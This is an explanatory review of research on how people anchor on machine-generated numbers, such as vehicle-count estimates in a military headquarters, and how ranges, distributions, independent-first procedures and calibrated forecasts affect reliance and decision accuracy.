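# Ranges, Distributions and Competing Estimates as Remedies for Anchoring on Machine-Generated Numbers

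## How a machine's number pulls human estimates, and four proposed remedies

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move toward a number they saw beforehand, called the anchor. A seller's asking price, for example, is an anchor for anyone judging what a house is worth. In a military headquarters, the anchor may come from software. A commander's staff has to estimate quantities that nobody can look up, such as the number of enemy vehicles in a valley or the hours a column needs to reach a bridge, and a planning or intelligence system may display a figure for each. Such a figure is a machine estimate, meaning a numerical output of an AI system or statistical model shown to a person who must judge the same quantity. It is often a point estimate, a single best guess with no statement of uncertainty. If the staff's own judgment drifts toward that figure whether or not it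 is right, the commander believes there are two independent opinions when there is little more than one.

### The wheel of fortune and fifty years of follow-up

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the experiment that made anchoring famous. They asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. An experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent, and the group that got 65 gave a median of 45 percent. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

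Schley and Weingarten (2026), in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 measured effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person in the high-anchor group gives a higher figure than about four out of five people in the low-anchor group. Journals prefer striking results, which inflates such averages. Schley and Weingarten found extensive bias of this kind, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it.

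The average is a poor forecast for any particular headquarters, though, because about 94 percent of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling. The effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, when it measures something else (a weight before a question about length, say), when people earn money for accuracy, and when they have been trained or prompted to resist it. It also shrinks when people learn whether the true value is above or below the anchor. The evidence on incentives conflicts, since *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found little or no benefit from them. Numbers that merely happen to be in view, such as the one on a football player's jersey, seem to have almost no effect, according to an analysis corrected for publication bias by Replication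 Index, a blog that re-examines psychological findings. *Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) found a moderate effect, smaller than early reports, across 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods.

Tversky and Kahneman's wheel was therefore a weak kind of anchor. A machine estimate is a strong kind because it is in the right units, concerns the quantity in question, and has some claim to be correct. Staff officers do have two advantages, knowledge of the subject and a reason to care about the answer. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, listed knowledge among the conditions associated with smaller anchoring effects.

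*Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) reports an experiment closer to the staff's situation. It used 62 questions in *Play the Future*, a mobile game whose players predict everyday outcomes such as share prices and flight times. The 549 players did not know they were in an experiment. Those who unlocked an extra hint saw either a high or a low figure, and for most questions both figures were true. For a flight from Toronto to Paris, one group saw the longest duration of the past ten days (6 hours 51 minutes) and the other saw the shortest (6 hours 23 minutes). Even accurate, relevant hints moved the two groups' predictions apart on practically every question. The hints influenced players with good records about as much as players with bad ones.

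In 12 further questions, the hint was a made-up but realistic prediction attributed to a member of the game's team. These hints consistently moved players' answers further than plain facts did, and the answers clustered more tightly. This should concern designers of planning systems, because a machine estimate is also a prediction that appears to come from an expert. But the game presented its predictor as a person with a first name, and nothing of value depended on the answers.

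### Why the number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number and move away from it but stop too early. The starting point need not come from outside. When they gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the median answer was 2,250, compared with 512 for the same product written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Later researchers described the process as a loop in which people check whether the current value seems plausible, shift it if it does not, and repeat until one passes. Since plausible values form a range, the person stops at its near edge. An officer who would believe anything between 100 and 300 vehicles would stop around 300 after starting from a machine estimate of 320, but around 100 after starting from 50. However, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying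 the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, proposed discarding the model's current version after four preregistered studies failed to show that people with less time stay closer to the anchor. They still think some model of adjustment is the best hope for the field.

A rival account, called selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to selective recall. As Bahník and Strack (2016) summarize it in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, considering whether the true value is above or below the anchor brings to mind information that agrees with the anchor, and people then base their estimate on that information. An officer who wonders whether there could be 320 vehicles recalls the long column on the northern road and the unusual fuel traffic, but not the empty assembly area, which would count against 320. This account has held up less well than adjustment in recent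 years. Harris and colleagues failed to replicate one of its key results in 2019, and Röseler, Incerti and colleagues treat the model as refuted.

The third explanation is that anchoring is reasonable. People seldom mention a number for no reason, so a person who hears one may sensibly treat it as a hint, and will rely on it more the less they know. This is consistent with the weaker effects of random anchors and the smaller effects among knowledgeable people. It does not fit a study in which Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson used digits from people's social security numbers as anchors, then asked whether the digits had been informative. About a third of the participants thought so, but the anchors affected them much less than they affected the others. This explanation still deserves the most serious consideration for machine estimates, because those numbers really do carry information.

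### Two measures of the pull

The anchoring index measures how far a number moves a group. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed it in 1995. Some people see a high anchor and some see a low one, and

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate (high anchor)} - \text{median estimate (low anchor)}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the groups' estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a separate group estimate each quantity without an anchor, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers. Their mean index was 0.49. Yasseri and Reher's players, who received true and relevant hints, had an index of 0.61.

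Weight of advice measures how far one person moves. The person first gives an estimate, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 such measurements from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way toward advice from a source that looked poor, 37% toward advice from a neutral source, and 48% toward advice from a source that looked expert. All three figures are below the 50% that would be reasonable if the participant and the adviser were equally good and independent judges. So the standard finding in research on advice is that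 people take too little of it, which seems at odds with fifty years of papers arguing that numbers move people too much.

Part of the puzzle is that the two measures capture different things. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, point out that a person who has already written down an estimate has two anchors, the advice and their own figure, and that weight of advice shows only which has more influence. A low weight may reflect careful scrutiny of the advice or stubbornness. The same work found that across 41 studies and 9,825 people, a person's susceptibility to anchoring on one question hardly predicted their susceptibility on another (the average correlation was about 0.13), so a test to help headquarters pick officers who resist anchors would measure mostly noise.

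The average weight a person gives to advice can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it 30% of the time. The mean weight is 0.3, yet the person never compromised. In the paper's experiment, 89 people judged the proportions of two colours in a moving display and then saw a machine's recommendation, and most of them did average. A staff section could include both officers who average and officers who switch between ignoring the advice and copying it.

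Weight of advice also requires an initial estimate, so it can be calculated only under an independent-first procedure, in which people record their own figure before they see the machine's. Under an advice-first procedure, people see the machine's estimate before forming their own, so a researcher has to measure its influence by comparing groups that saw different numbers or none.

### When moving toward the machine is right

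Suppose an intelligence section estimates that there are 200 enemy vehicles in a valley. The errors in its past estimates of this kind have a standard deviation of 60 vehicles, so about two thirds of those estimates fell within 60 vehicles of the truth. A machine estimates 320 vehicles, with a standard deviation of 40. What should the section report?

Bates and Granger answered the general question in 1969, in work that the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) treats as the start of the field. Let $h$ be the human estimate and $m$ the machine's, and report $(1-w)h + wm$, where $w$ is the weight on the machine. If neither source is biased, meaning that neither runs systematically high or low, the combination has no bias either. If their errors are also independent, its error variance is

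$$(1-w)^2\sigma_h^2 + w^2\sigma_m^2$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are the two standard deviations. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this smallest:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

The best weight on the machine's estimate is the human's error variance divided by the sum of the human's and the machine's error variances. For the valley that is 3,600 / (3,600 + 1,600), or 0.69, which gives a best combined estimate of 283. A careful section should therefore move 83 vehicles toward the machine's estimate, and nobody should count that shift as an error. If the section reports 310, its weight of advice is 110 / 120, or 0.92, which is more than the evidence justifies.

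How much does the excess cost?

| Weight on the machine | Reported estimate | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 200 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 236 | 44 |
| 0.50 | 260 | 36 |
| 0.69 (best) | 283 | 33 |
| 0.92 | 310 | 37 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 320 | 40 |

Reporting 310 is only slightly worse than reporting 283. It is better on average than trusting either source alone, and clearly better than the 30% shift typical of advice experiments. In this example, people's usual reluctance to take advice hurts accuracy more than relying almost entirely on the machine, but the reverse would be true with a worse machine. People in a recent forecasting experiment fell between the typical 30% shift and near-complete reliance. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) put the weight on a single piece of advice at 0.65 when it came from a company's AI and 0.55 when it came from a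 personal AI or a human expert. Another calculation gave lower weights, including 0.41 for the personal AI, so the measured size of the pull depends on the method.

The formula needs inputs that a real section may not have, including the size of the section's own error. Tversky and Kahneman reported that when people state a range that should contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth falls outside it in about 30% of cases. Such overconfident ranges are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated and actual frequencies disagree. If the section believes its standard deviation is 30 vehicles when it is really 60, the formula gives the machine's number a weight of 0.36 and returns an estimate of 243. The error of that combined estimate has a standard deviation of 41 vehicles, compared with 33 under the best weight and 60 for the section's estimate alone.

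The assumption of independence is even weaker. A section and a model working from the same overhead images will count the same decoys. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the machine then rises to 0.86 and the best estimate to 303, so 310 no longer looks like much of a mistake. Combining the two estimates also helps very little, since the combined error has a standard deviation of 39, against 40 for the machine alone. Above a correlation of two thirds, the best weight on the machine would exceed 1 and the section's figure would get a negative weight.

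Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied the harder case where the person does not know how good the machine is. Their rule removes the part of the machine's estimate that could be predicted from the human's own, then adds a cautious fraction of the remainder to the human's estimate. This is certain to reduce the average squared error if the person can count on the machine following the truth to at least some minimum degree, and its errors not tending to go the same way as the human's. If the errors do go the same way, the guarantee holds only when the machine is good enough, and the human noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error. Byun and Wilder see that as a drift from assisting people to replacing them. They also found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social science questions. Prompting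 a model to concentrate on factors that others might miss lowered the correlations but did not reliably remove them. None of those questions were military, but a shared feed of images and reports gives no reason to expect less correlation in a headquarters.

### Four remedies and two goals

Each of the four remedies tries to interrupt a different step between seeing a number and settling on an estimate. Showing a prediction interval (a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 80%) or a distribution display (a picture of how likely each possible value is) removes the single starting point from which people adjust too little. It also provides the $\sigma_m$ needed to calculate the best weight. Showing several models' estimates side by side is meant to stop people from treating one figure as all the information there is. This works only to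 the extent that the models are wrong in different ways. If their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to miss in the same direction on the same case, five estimates can be no more informative than one. An independent-first procedure withholds the machine estimate until the staff have recorded their own, so it cannot shape their first judgment. Their estimate also stays separate enough for someone to combine the two without counting the machine twice. Consider-the-opposite, an instruction to list reasons why the number may be wrong before judging, targets selective recall by making people consider the evidence they neglected. Selective recall has the worst recent record among the explanations for anchoring, although the remedy could still work for some other reason.

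These remedies can serve two goals, reducing the number's pull and making decisions more accurate, and the goals can conflict. A remedy that brings the section's estimate down from 310 to 283 achieves both. One that brings it down to 236 cuts the pull by two thirds but raises the typical error from 37 vehicles to 44. An experimenter who measured only weight of advice would report a success, even though the section would have exchanged mild overreliance (following a machine when it is wrong) for a worse case of underreliance (rejecting it when it is right). Pull is also much easier to measure, because measuring accuracy requires the true number of vehicles, which a headquarters may learn weeks later or never.

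A decision also depends on more than the best guess. Suppose the commander needs a second battalion if there are more than 350 vehicles in the valley. An estimate of 320 with no range looks reassuring because it is below that threshold. But if the machine's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40, its estimate alone implies a 23% chance that there are more than 350. Combining it properly with the section's own estimate lowers the chance to about 2%. An interval on the screen could therefore help an officer give the commander better advice about the battalion, even if the officer moved just as far toward 320 as they would have without it.

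## Twelve forecasting experiments that put an interval around a model's best guess

A range is the easiest of the four remedies to add, since most statistical models can calculate one along with their best guess. It is meant to make an officer who reads "between 240 and 400" beside 320 treat 320 with more caution, but the largest set of experiments on the question points slightly the other way. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 people in the United States. In 11 of the 12, people relied more on a best guess when an interval came with it.

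### How the studies worked and what they found

Ten of the studies were about sport. Participants typed their own forecast for each upcoming game, such as the total points two American football teams would score. They then saw the game again, with their forecast next to the best guess of an adviser, usually a statistical model. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the adviser's best guess, for example 45 points. The others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies the participants then chose which of the two forecasts to submit for each game, and they earned between 5 and 25 cents for each one that came close enough. In Study 3 they made one choice for all the games. In Studies 10 and 11 they typed a revised figure instead, so Gaertig and Simmons could calculate the weight of advice.

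The table gives the share of choices that went to the adviser, or the weight of advice for Studies 10 and 11. The last column marks the statistically significant differences.

| Study | What people forecast | People | Interval | Without interval | With interval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball, one team's points | 381 | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | no |
| 2 | Basketball, one team's points | 377 | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | yes |
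| 3 | Basketball, one team's points | 376 | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | yes |
| 4 | Baseball, total hits | 1,076 | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | no |
| 5 | Baseball, total hits | 1,222 | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | no |
| 6 | Baseball, total hits (random advice) | 1,233 | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | yes |
| 7 | Baseball, total hits (good or random advice) | 1,205 | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | no |
| 8 | American football, total points | 1,156 | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | yes |
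| 9 | American football, total points | 3,842 | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | yes |
| 10 | American football, total points | 1,166 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.32 | no |
| 11 | COVID-19 deaths | 3,622 | 95% | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| 12 | Survey answers | 1,959 | 75% | 34.8% | 40.6% | yes |
| 12 | Survey answers | 1,959 | 95% | 34.8% | 40.8% | yes |

In the sports studies, the interval added about 3 percentage points to the share of people who followed the adviser. Study 11 is the closest to a staff estimate, because people could adjust their figure by any amount and the subject was serious. On 10 July 2020, participants learned that COVID-19 had killed 133,290 people in the United States, and they forecast the toll on 1 August. Each then saw the forecast of one of 16 epidemic models. One model forecast 146,000 deaths, with a 95% chance of a figure between 140,000 and 158,000. The actual toll was 152,870. The interval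 raised the weight of advice by 0.04. If an intelligence section first estimated 200 vehicles and then saw a machine's estimate of 320, an increase of that size would move its revised estimate about five vehicles closer to the machine's.

The interval affected participants' choices much less than their attachment to their own forecasts did. Even when they saw an interval, they chose their own forecast between 50% and 82% of the time. Yet in every study where Gaertig and Simmons meant the advice to be good, the adviser's forecasts were closer to the truth on average than the participants' were.

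The interval also did not help people tell good advice from bad. In Study 7, some participants received good forecasts and others received the same forecasts shifted at random by five to eight hits. People followed the shifted forecasts 8 percentage points less often, so they had some sense of the difference. But adding the interval made people more likely to follow both kinds of forecast, by about the same amount. In Study 6, the adviser's figures were random throughout, and participants' own forecasts were more accurate. More people still switched to the adviser's figures when they came with an interval. In Studies 4 to 6, Gaertig and Simmons also showed some people how the adviser had done on recent games, which did not change the interval's effect.

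### Inside or outside the range

Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations. One is that people know football scores are uncertain, so an adviser who admits it seems more competent. Study 12 gives this some support. Participants guessed how 100 earlier respondents had answered questions such as whether they preferred politics to sports, then saw an adviser's guess and rated the accuracy of both guesses on a nine-point scale. Adding an interval to the adviser's guess raised its average rating from 5.37 to about 5.7 and left people's ratings of their own guesses unchanged. When Gaertig and Simmons controlled for the adviser's rating, the interval's effect on choices fell from 5.9 percentage points to 2.1.

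The other explanation is that people use the interval to check their own figure. If it falls inside, they keep it because it looks reasonable, and if it falls outside, they conclude that they are probably wrong. Gaertig and Simmons tested this by splitting participants by whether their first forecast lay inside the interval. The comparison is fair because people made that forecast before they saw any advice, but the analysis was exploratory. Of the eleven studies that allowed the test, showing the interval made people outside it follow the advice significantly more in eight, and people inside it in only two. In Study 11, the interval raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 for people outside it and lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 for people inside.

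Suppose the section estimates 200 vehicles and the screen shows 320 with a 95% range of 240 to 400. The section's estimate is outside the range, and using the weights from Study 11, it would report 267, compared with 259 if it had seen 320 alone. If the range were 180 to 460, the section's estimate would be inside it, and the section would report 244 instead of 252. The best guess is 320 in both cases, but the section moves closer to it when the range is narrower.

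A careful section should respond in roughly this way. A 95% range of 240 to 400 implies that the machine's errors have a standard deviation of about 40 vehicles, which makes the best combined estimate 283. A range of 180 to 460 implies a standard deviation of about 70, which lowers the best weight on the machine's estimate to 0.42 and the best combined estimate to 251. The narrow range therefore moves the section's estimate closer to the best one, while the wide range moves it from almost exactly right to slightly too low.

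Still, checking whether a figure is inside a range is much cruder than weighing two sources. First estimates of 235 and 245 vehicles are nearly the same, yet only the second is inside the narrower range. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, found a similar all-or-nothing reading when people judged forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions after the event. Outcomes anywhere inside a wide range seemed equally well predicted, largely regardless of their distance from the most likely value. An officer who reads ranges this way might move from 200 only to 240, where the disagreement with the machine seems to disappear. That is a weight of 0.33, about half of what the evidence supports.

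### A range with no best guess

All 12 studies showed the interval with a best guess, so we can't tell from them whether a range alone would anchor people less. Removing the best guess may not help, because people shown a range of 240 to 400 can still work out that the midpoint is 320.

Two other papers tested ranges alone, with different results. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* (2021) reports four experiments that compared point anchors with interval anchors. A typical point anchor is the question of whether you would want a computer that costs more or less than $1,000, and the interval version gives a range of $800 to $1,200. Both kinds strongly affected later judgments, with no significant difference between them. This does not prove that their effects are equal, and the anchors were irrelevant information, not forecasts. But unlike the 12 studies, these experiments directly tested how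 a range affects people who had not yet committed to a figure of their own.

Daschner and Obermaier, in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, came closer to the staff's situation. They tested how often people making business forecasts use an algorithm's advice when it is worse than their own judgment. In the first experiment, feedback on past performance made people use later advice more, including the bad advice. In the second, they replaced the point estimate with a forecast interval, and the results suggested that this might curb the use of bad advice. The benefit weakened as the intervals became less informative. They call intervals only a potential countermeasure, which seems right for one online experiment.

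Both findings could be true. A range could anchor people as strongly as a point estimate on average while still helping them see when the model's estimate is uncertain. That would be useful to a headquarters, but it is a different benefit from resistance to anchoring.

### Asking people for the range instead

A headquarters could also leave the machine's figure as it is and ask its own staff for a range. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this in a preregistered experiment with 732 people. Participants estimated the prices of double rooms in four-star hotels in central Rome on one particular night. Most first judged whether the average price was higher or lower than an anchor of either $134 or $546. These were the lowest and highest real prices that night, though the participants did not know it. Some participants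 then estimated the average price, while others drew a distribution of prices by dragging the bars of a chart, one for each $50 step from $0 to $799.

Among people who stated an average, the low-anchor group said $292 and the high-anchor group $481, a gap of $189. Among people who drew a distribution, the distributions averaged $339 and $418, a gap of about $80. The anchoring index fell from 0.53 to 0.16. This reduction is much larger than any in the 12 studies, and it would not require changing the machine's display.

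However, some of it may come from the drawing tool. Spreading the bars widely across a scale from $0 to $799 pulls their average toward the middle, near $400, which alone would raise the low answers and lower the high ones. People who saw no anchor drew distributions with an average of $363, but gave $341 when they had to state the average directly. Holm and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the analysis without the outermost bars, so the very ends of the scale are not responsible.

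The anchors also changed the shape of the distributions people drew. The standard deviation averaged $151 without an anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one, and the anchored distributions leaned toward the anchor. People became more certain after seeing a number with no stated connection to the truth. This matters for the decision about a second battalion, because a distribution that is too narrow can put too little probability on the dangerous cases. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* also separates the effect of advice on a person's best guess from its effect on the probabilities they give to every possible answer, and examines how even good advice can make people more overconfident.

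Asking people for their lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate seems to achieve little. Several protocols for consulting experts use this order, partly to stop people anchoring on their own first figure. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) compared it with the reverse order in three experiments. The paper is aimed at intelligence analysts, but the participants were members of the public answering questions about percentages. The order made no significant difference to accuracy in eight of nine tests, and it did not affect how well people's confidence matched their success. So the gain in the Rome experiment, if it is genuine, probably depends on drawing the full distribution, and it has yet to be shown in a task where the anchor is a real forecast.

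### Whether the range is honest

The discussion so far assumes that the range is well calibrated, but the ranges in Study 12 were not. For each question, Gaertig and Simmons randomly set the adviser's guess to the true answer, 5 above or below it, or 11 above or below it. The 75% interval extended 5 or 6 either side of the guess, and the 95% interval extended 7 to 10. Both therefore contained the true answer in three of the five cases, or 60% of the time. Participants followed the 95% intervals as readily as the 75% ones, but they received no feedback that could have shown them the intervals were miscalibrated.

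A language model that supplies figures to a planning system is likely to produce ranges of this kind. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026. The questions came from news articles, and nearly a fifth concerned politics and geopolitics. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 older articles before answering. No model's intervals contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%.

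The intervals failed most often on large numbers, where a headquarters might most want help. For true values between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained the answer more than 80% of the time, but for values above 100,000 most fell below 65%. Models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off, but not wide enough. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90% out of the request, the share of GPT-5.4's intervals that contained the truth fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and the share for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. This matters in practice because models often add a range that nobody requested. When asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave a figure with a "plausible range" but no probability.

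Other tests found errors in the same direction but of very different sizes. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that 95% intervals from several models contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time. Making the models reason for longer widened the intervals but did not significantly improve coverage. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, extra reasoning usually helped, though not for GPT-5.1. Moore's preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. All of these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer versions generally did better than older ones, so the best current models may be better calibrated.

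In the valley, moderate overconfidence of this kind would do little harm, but severe overconfidence would remove most of the benefit of using the machine. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that holds the truth 79.1% of the time is too narrow by a factor of about 1.3, and one that holds it 61.5% of the time is too narrow by about 1.9. If the section believes the range of 240 to 400, it gives the machine a weight of 0.69. With the smaller factor, the error in the section's combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 41 vehicles, compared with 39 at the right weight. With the larger factor, the standard deviation is 56 vehicles, compared with 47 at the right weight and 60 if the section ignored the machine.

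A headquarters can repair the ranges if it keeps records. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe a method called conformal prediction. It starts from past cases in which the machine gave a range from $L_i$ to $U_i$ and the true value $y_i$ later became known. For each case, calculate how far the truth lay beyond the nearer end of the range:

$$s_i = \max(L_i - y_i,\; y_i - U_i)$$

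The score is negative if the truth fell inside the machine's range. The method sorts the $n$ scores from smallest to largest. For a 95% range, it takes the score in position $0.95 \times (n+1)$, rounded up, and widens every future range by that amount at both ends. With 19 past cases the position is 19, so the method uses the largest score. If that score is 60 vehicles, a displayed range of 240 to 400 becomes 180 to 460, which includes the section's estimate of 200 that the original range excluded.

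Epstein and colleagues tried the method on three small, now-dated models. The models' 99% intervals contained the truth about 65% of the time, and that share hardly changed whether the models were asked for 90% or 99.8% intervals, so the stated probability meant almost nothing. After the correction, the 99% intervals contained the truth 99% of the time. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also reports coverage close to 95% in most cases after a similar correction. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. It no longer holds if an enemy starts to use decoys, and a headquarters that never learns the true counts cannot apply the method at all.

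### Is closer following a gain?

Gaertig and Simmons recommend intervals to advisers who want to persuade, and they point out that the people whom the interval moved most, those whose forecasts lay outside it, would benefit most from good advice. The arithmetic of combining estimates supports them, though the gain is tiny. At the weights from Study 11, the range of 240 to 400 would lower the standard deviation of the section's error from 36 vehicles to 35, provided the range accurately reflects the model's uncertainty. People in these studies were also much more likely to ignore a good model than to follow a bad one.

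The argument depends on the machine being better than the person, and the interval doesn't help people find out whether it is. Even when the advice was random, more people followed it if it came with an interval. Random advice may be rare in practice, but ranges that are too narrow are common, and they leave more people who reasonably disagree outside the range, where the pressure to give in is strongest.

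The 12 studies are indirect evidence about anchoring in the strict sense, because participants always made their own estimate before they saw the adviser's, and the studies compared the same number with and without a range rather than a high number with a low one. They show that adding a range does not reduce a number's influence on people who have already made an estimate. An officer who opens a planning screen usually has not made one. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* provides the best evidence on people in that position, and it also found that adding a range did not reduce the number's influence.

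The participants were also members of the public who worked online for small payments, without a deadline, and most of them were forecasting sport. Between 5% and 30% of the sports forecasts fell outside the interval, compared with 76% of the forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, which few people had practice estimating. Estimating the number of vehicles in an unfamiliar valley is probably more like forecasting those deaths than forecasting football scores. If so, showing a range on a headquarters screen would tend to move the staff's estimates closer to the machine's, which could make them more or less accurate.

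## Overnight frost and bus arrivals: intervals, worst cases and distributions in everyday decisions

Gaertig and Simmons asked whether an interval makes people follow a forecast. Two other groups asked whether seeing the uncertainty helps people make better choices, which matters more to a commander. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues at the University of Washington used weather forecasts, and Matthew Kay, Jessica Hullman and others used predicted bus arrivals. Both groups paid people according to how well they chose, and people who saw the odds usually did better than people who saw a single figure. But most of these experiments measured decisions, not how much the figure shifted people's own estimates.

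### The cost-loss rule

In Joslyn's main task, the player has to keep a town's roads free of ice. Each night the player sees a forecast of the lowest temperature and decides whether to salt the roads. Salting costs $1,000, and not salting brings a $6,000 penalty if the temperature falls to 32°F or below. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues devised the original game in *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (2006). LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes in full the version used in Joslyn and LeClerc's 2012 paper.

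Let $C$ be the cost of the precaution, $L$ the loss it prevents and $p$ the chance of frost. A player who does nothing loses $pL$ on average, so salting is worth its price when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Salting costs $1,000 and a frost on unsalted roads costs $6,000, so the player should salt when the chance of frost is above 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. Suppose the forecast is 35°F with a 20% chance of frost. Not salting costs 0.20 × $6,000 = $1,200 on average, so the player should spend the $1,000, even though the best guess is three degrees above freezing. With a 12% chance, not salting costs only $720 on average, so the player should not salt.

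The same rule applies to the battalion. Suppose sending it needlessly does one sixth as much harm as lacking it when there are more than 350 vehicles in the valley. The commander should send it if the chance of more than 350 exceeds 17%. The machine's estimate alone implies a 23% chance, which would justify sending the battalion. Adding the section's own estimate lowers the chance to 2%, which would not.

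The rule works only if the probability is accurate. If the machine gave its standard deviation as 30 when it was 40, the chance would appear to be 16% instead of 23%, and a commander relying on the machine alone would keep the battalion back by mistake. Qin and Andriushchenko found about this degree of overconfidence in the best language models they tested. The rule also minimizes the average loss over many nights, but a commander may face the choice only once, with lives at risk either way.

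### Better choices with worse forecasts

In LeClerc's first experiment, 304 students each played 120 nights. They earned a dollar for every $1,000 they finished with beyond what salting every night would have left them. On half of the nights the forecast missed by 3.3°F on average. On the other half the students saw the same forecast temperatures, but LeClerc had doubled the errors.

One group saw only the temperature. Another also read the chance of frost as a percentage, and a third read it as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The fourth group got the temperature and a computer system's recommendation on whether to salt. The system applied the 17% rule correctly, but the players did not know how it worked.

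To remove luck from the results, LeClerc scored each choice by its average cost and compared that with the best possible choice. The table shows the avoidable loss per night for the 150 players who saw the accurate forecasts first, and their average trust in the forecasts on a five-point scale.

| Forecast | Accurate forecasts | Inaccurate forecasts | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
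| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Both ways of giving the odds removed roughly a third of the avoidable loss, and the saving in dollars was larger when the forecasts were poor. When forecast errors double, frost becomes more likely after a forecast of 35°F. In the inaccurate half, the chance of frost never fell below 26%, so the right policy was to salt every night. On nights when salting was right in both halves, players who saw the odds salted 64% of the time with accurate forecasts and 72% with inaccurate ones. Players without the odds noticed that the forecasts were bad and responded by salting less, going from 63% to 58%.

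An intelligence section could easily make the same mistake. If the machine estimates 320 vehicles and the threshold is 350, doubling the estimate's standard deviation from 40 to 80 raises the chance of exceeding the threshold from 23% to 35%. Officers who learn that the machine is unreliable may discount its warning, even though its unreliability is a reason to prepare.

The benefit vanished among players who saw the inaccurate forecasts first. Their choices were about equally poor in all four groups, and they stayed worse on the accurate nights that followed. Players also trusted accurate forecasts less if they had seen the inaccurate ones first, rating them 2.36 out of 5 instead of 2.86. LeClerc says the odds insulate forecasters against distrust, but that goes somewhat beyond the data. Players who saw the odds trusted the forecasts more throughout, but their trust did not fall significantly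 less than other players' when the errors doubled.

Showing a small percentage also encouraged some players to gamble. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, players who saw it as a percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for players who saw only a temperature. Few players seem to have worked out the rule for when to salt. Of the 155 who saw the odds and described their strategy, two mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. Among those who named a cut-off, the average was 31% in one group and 27 days out of 100 in the other. The correct cut-off was 17%.

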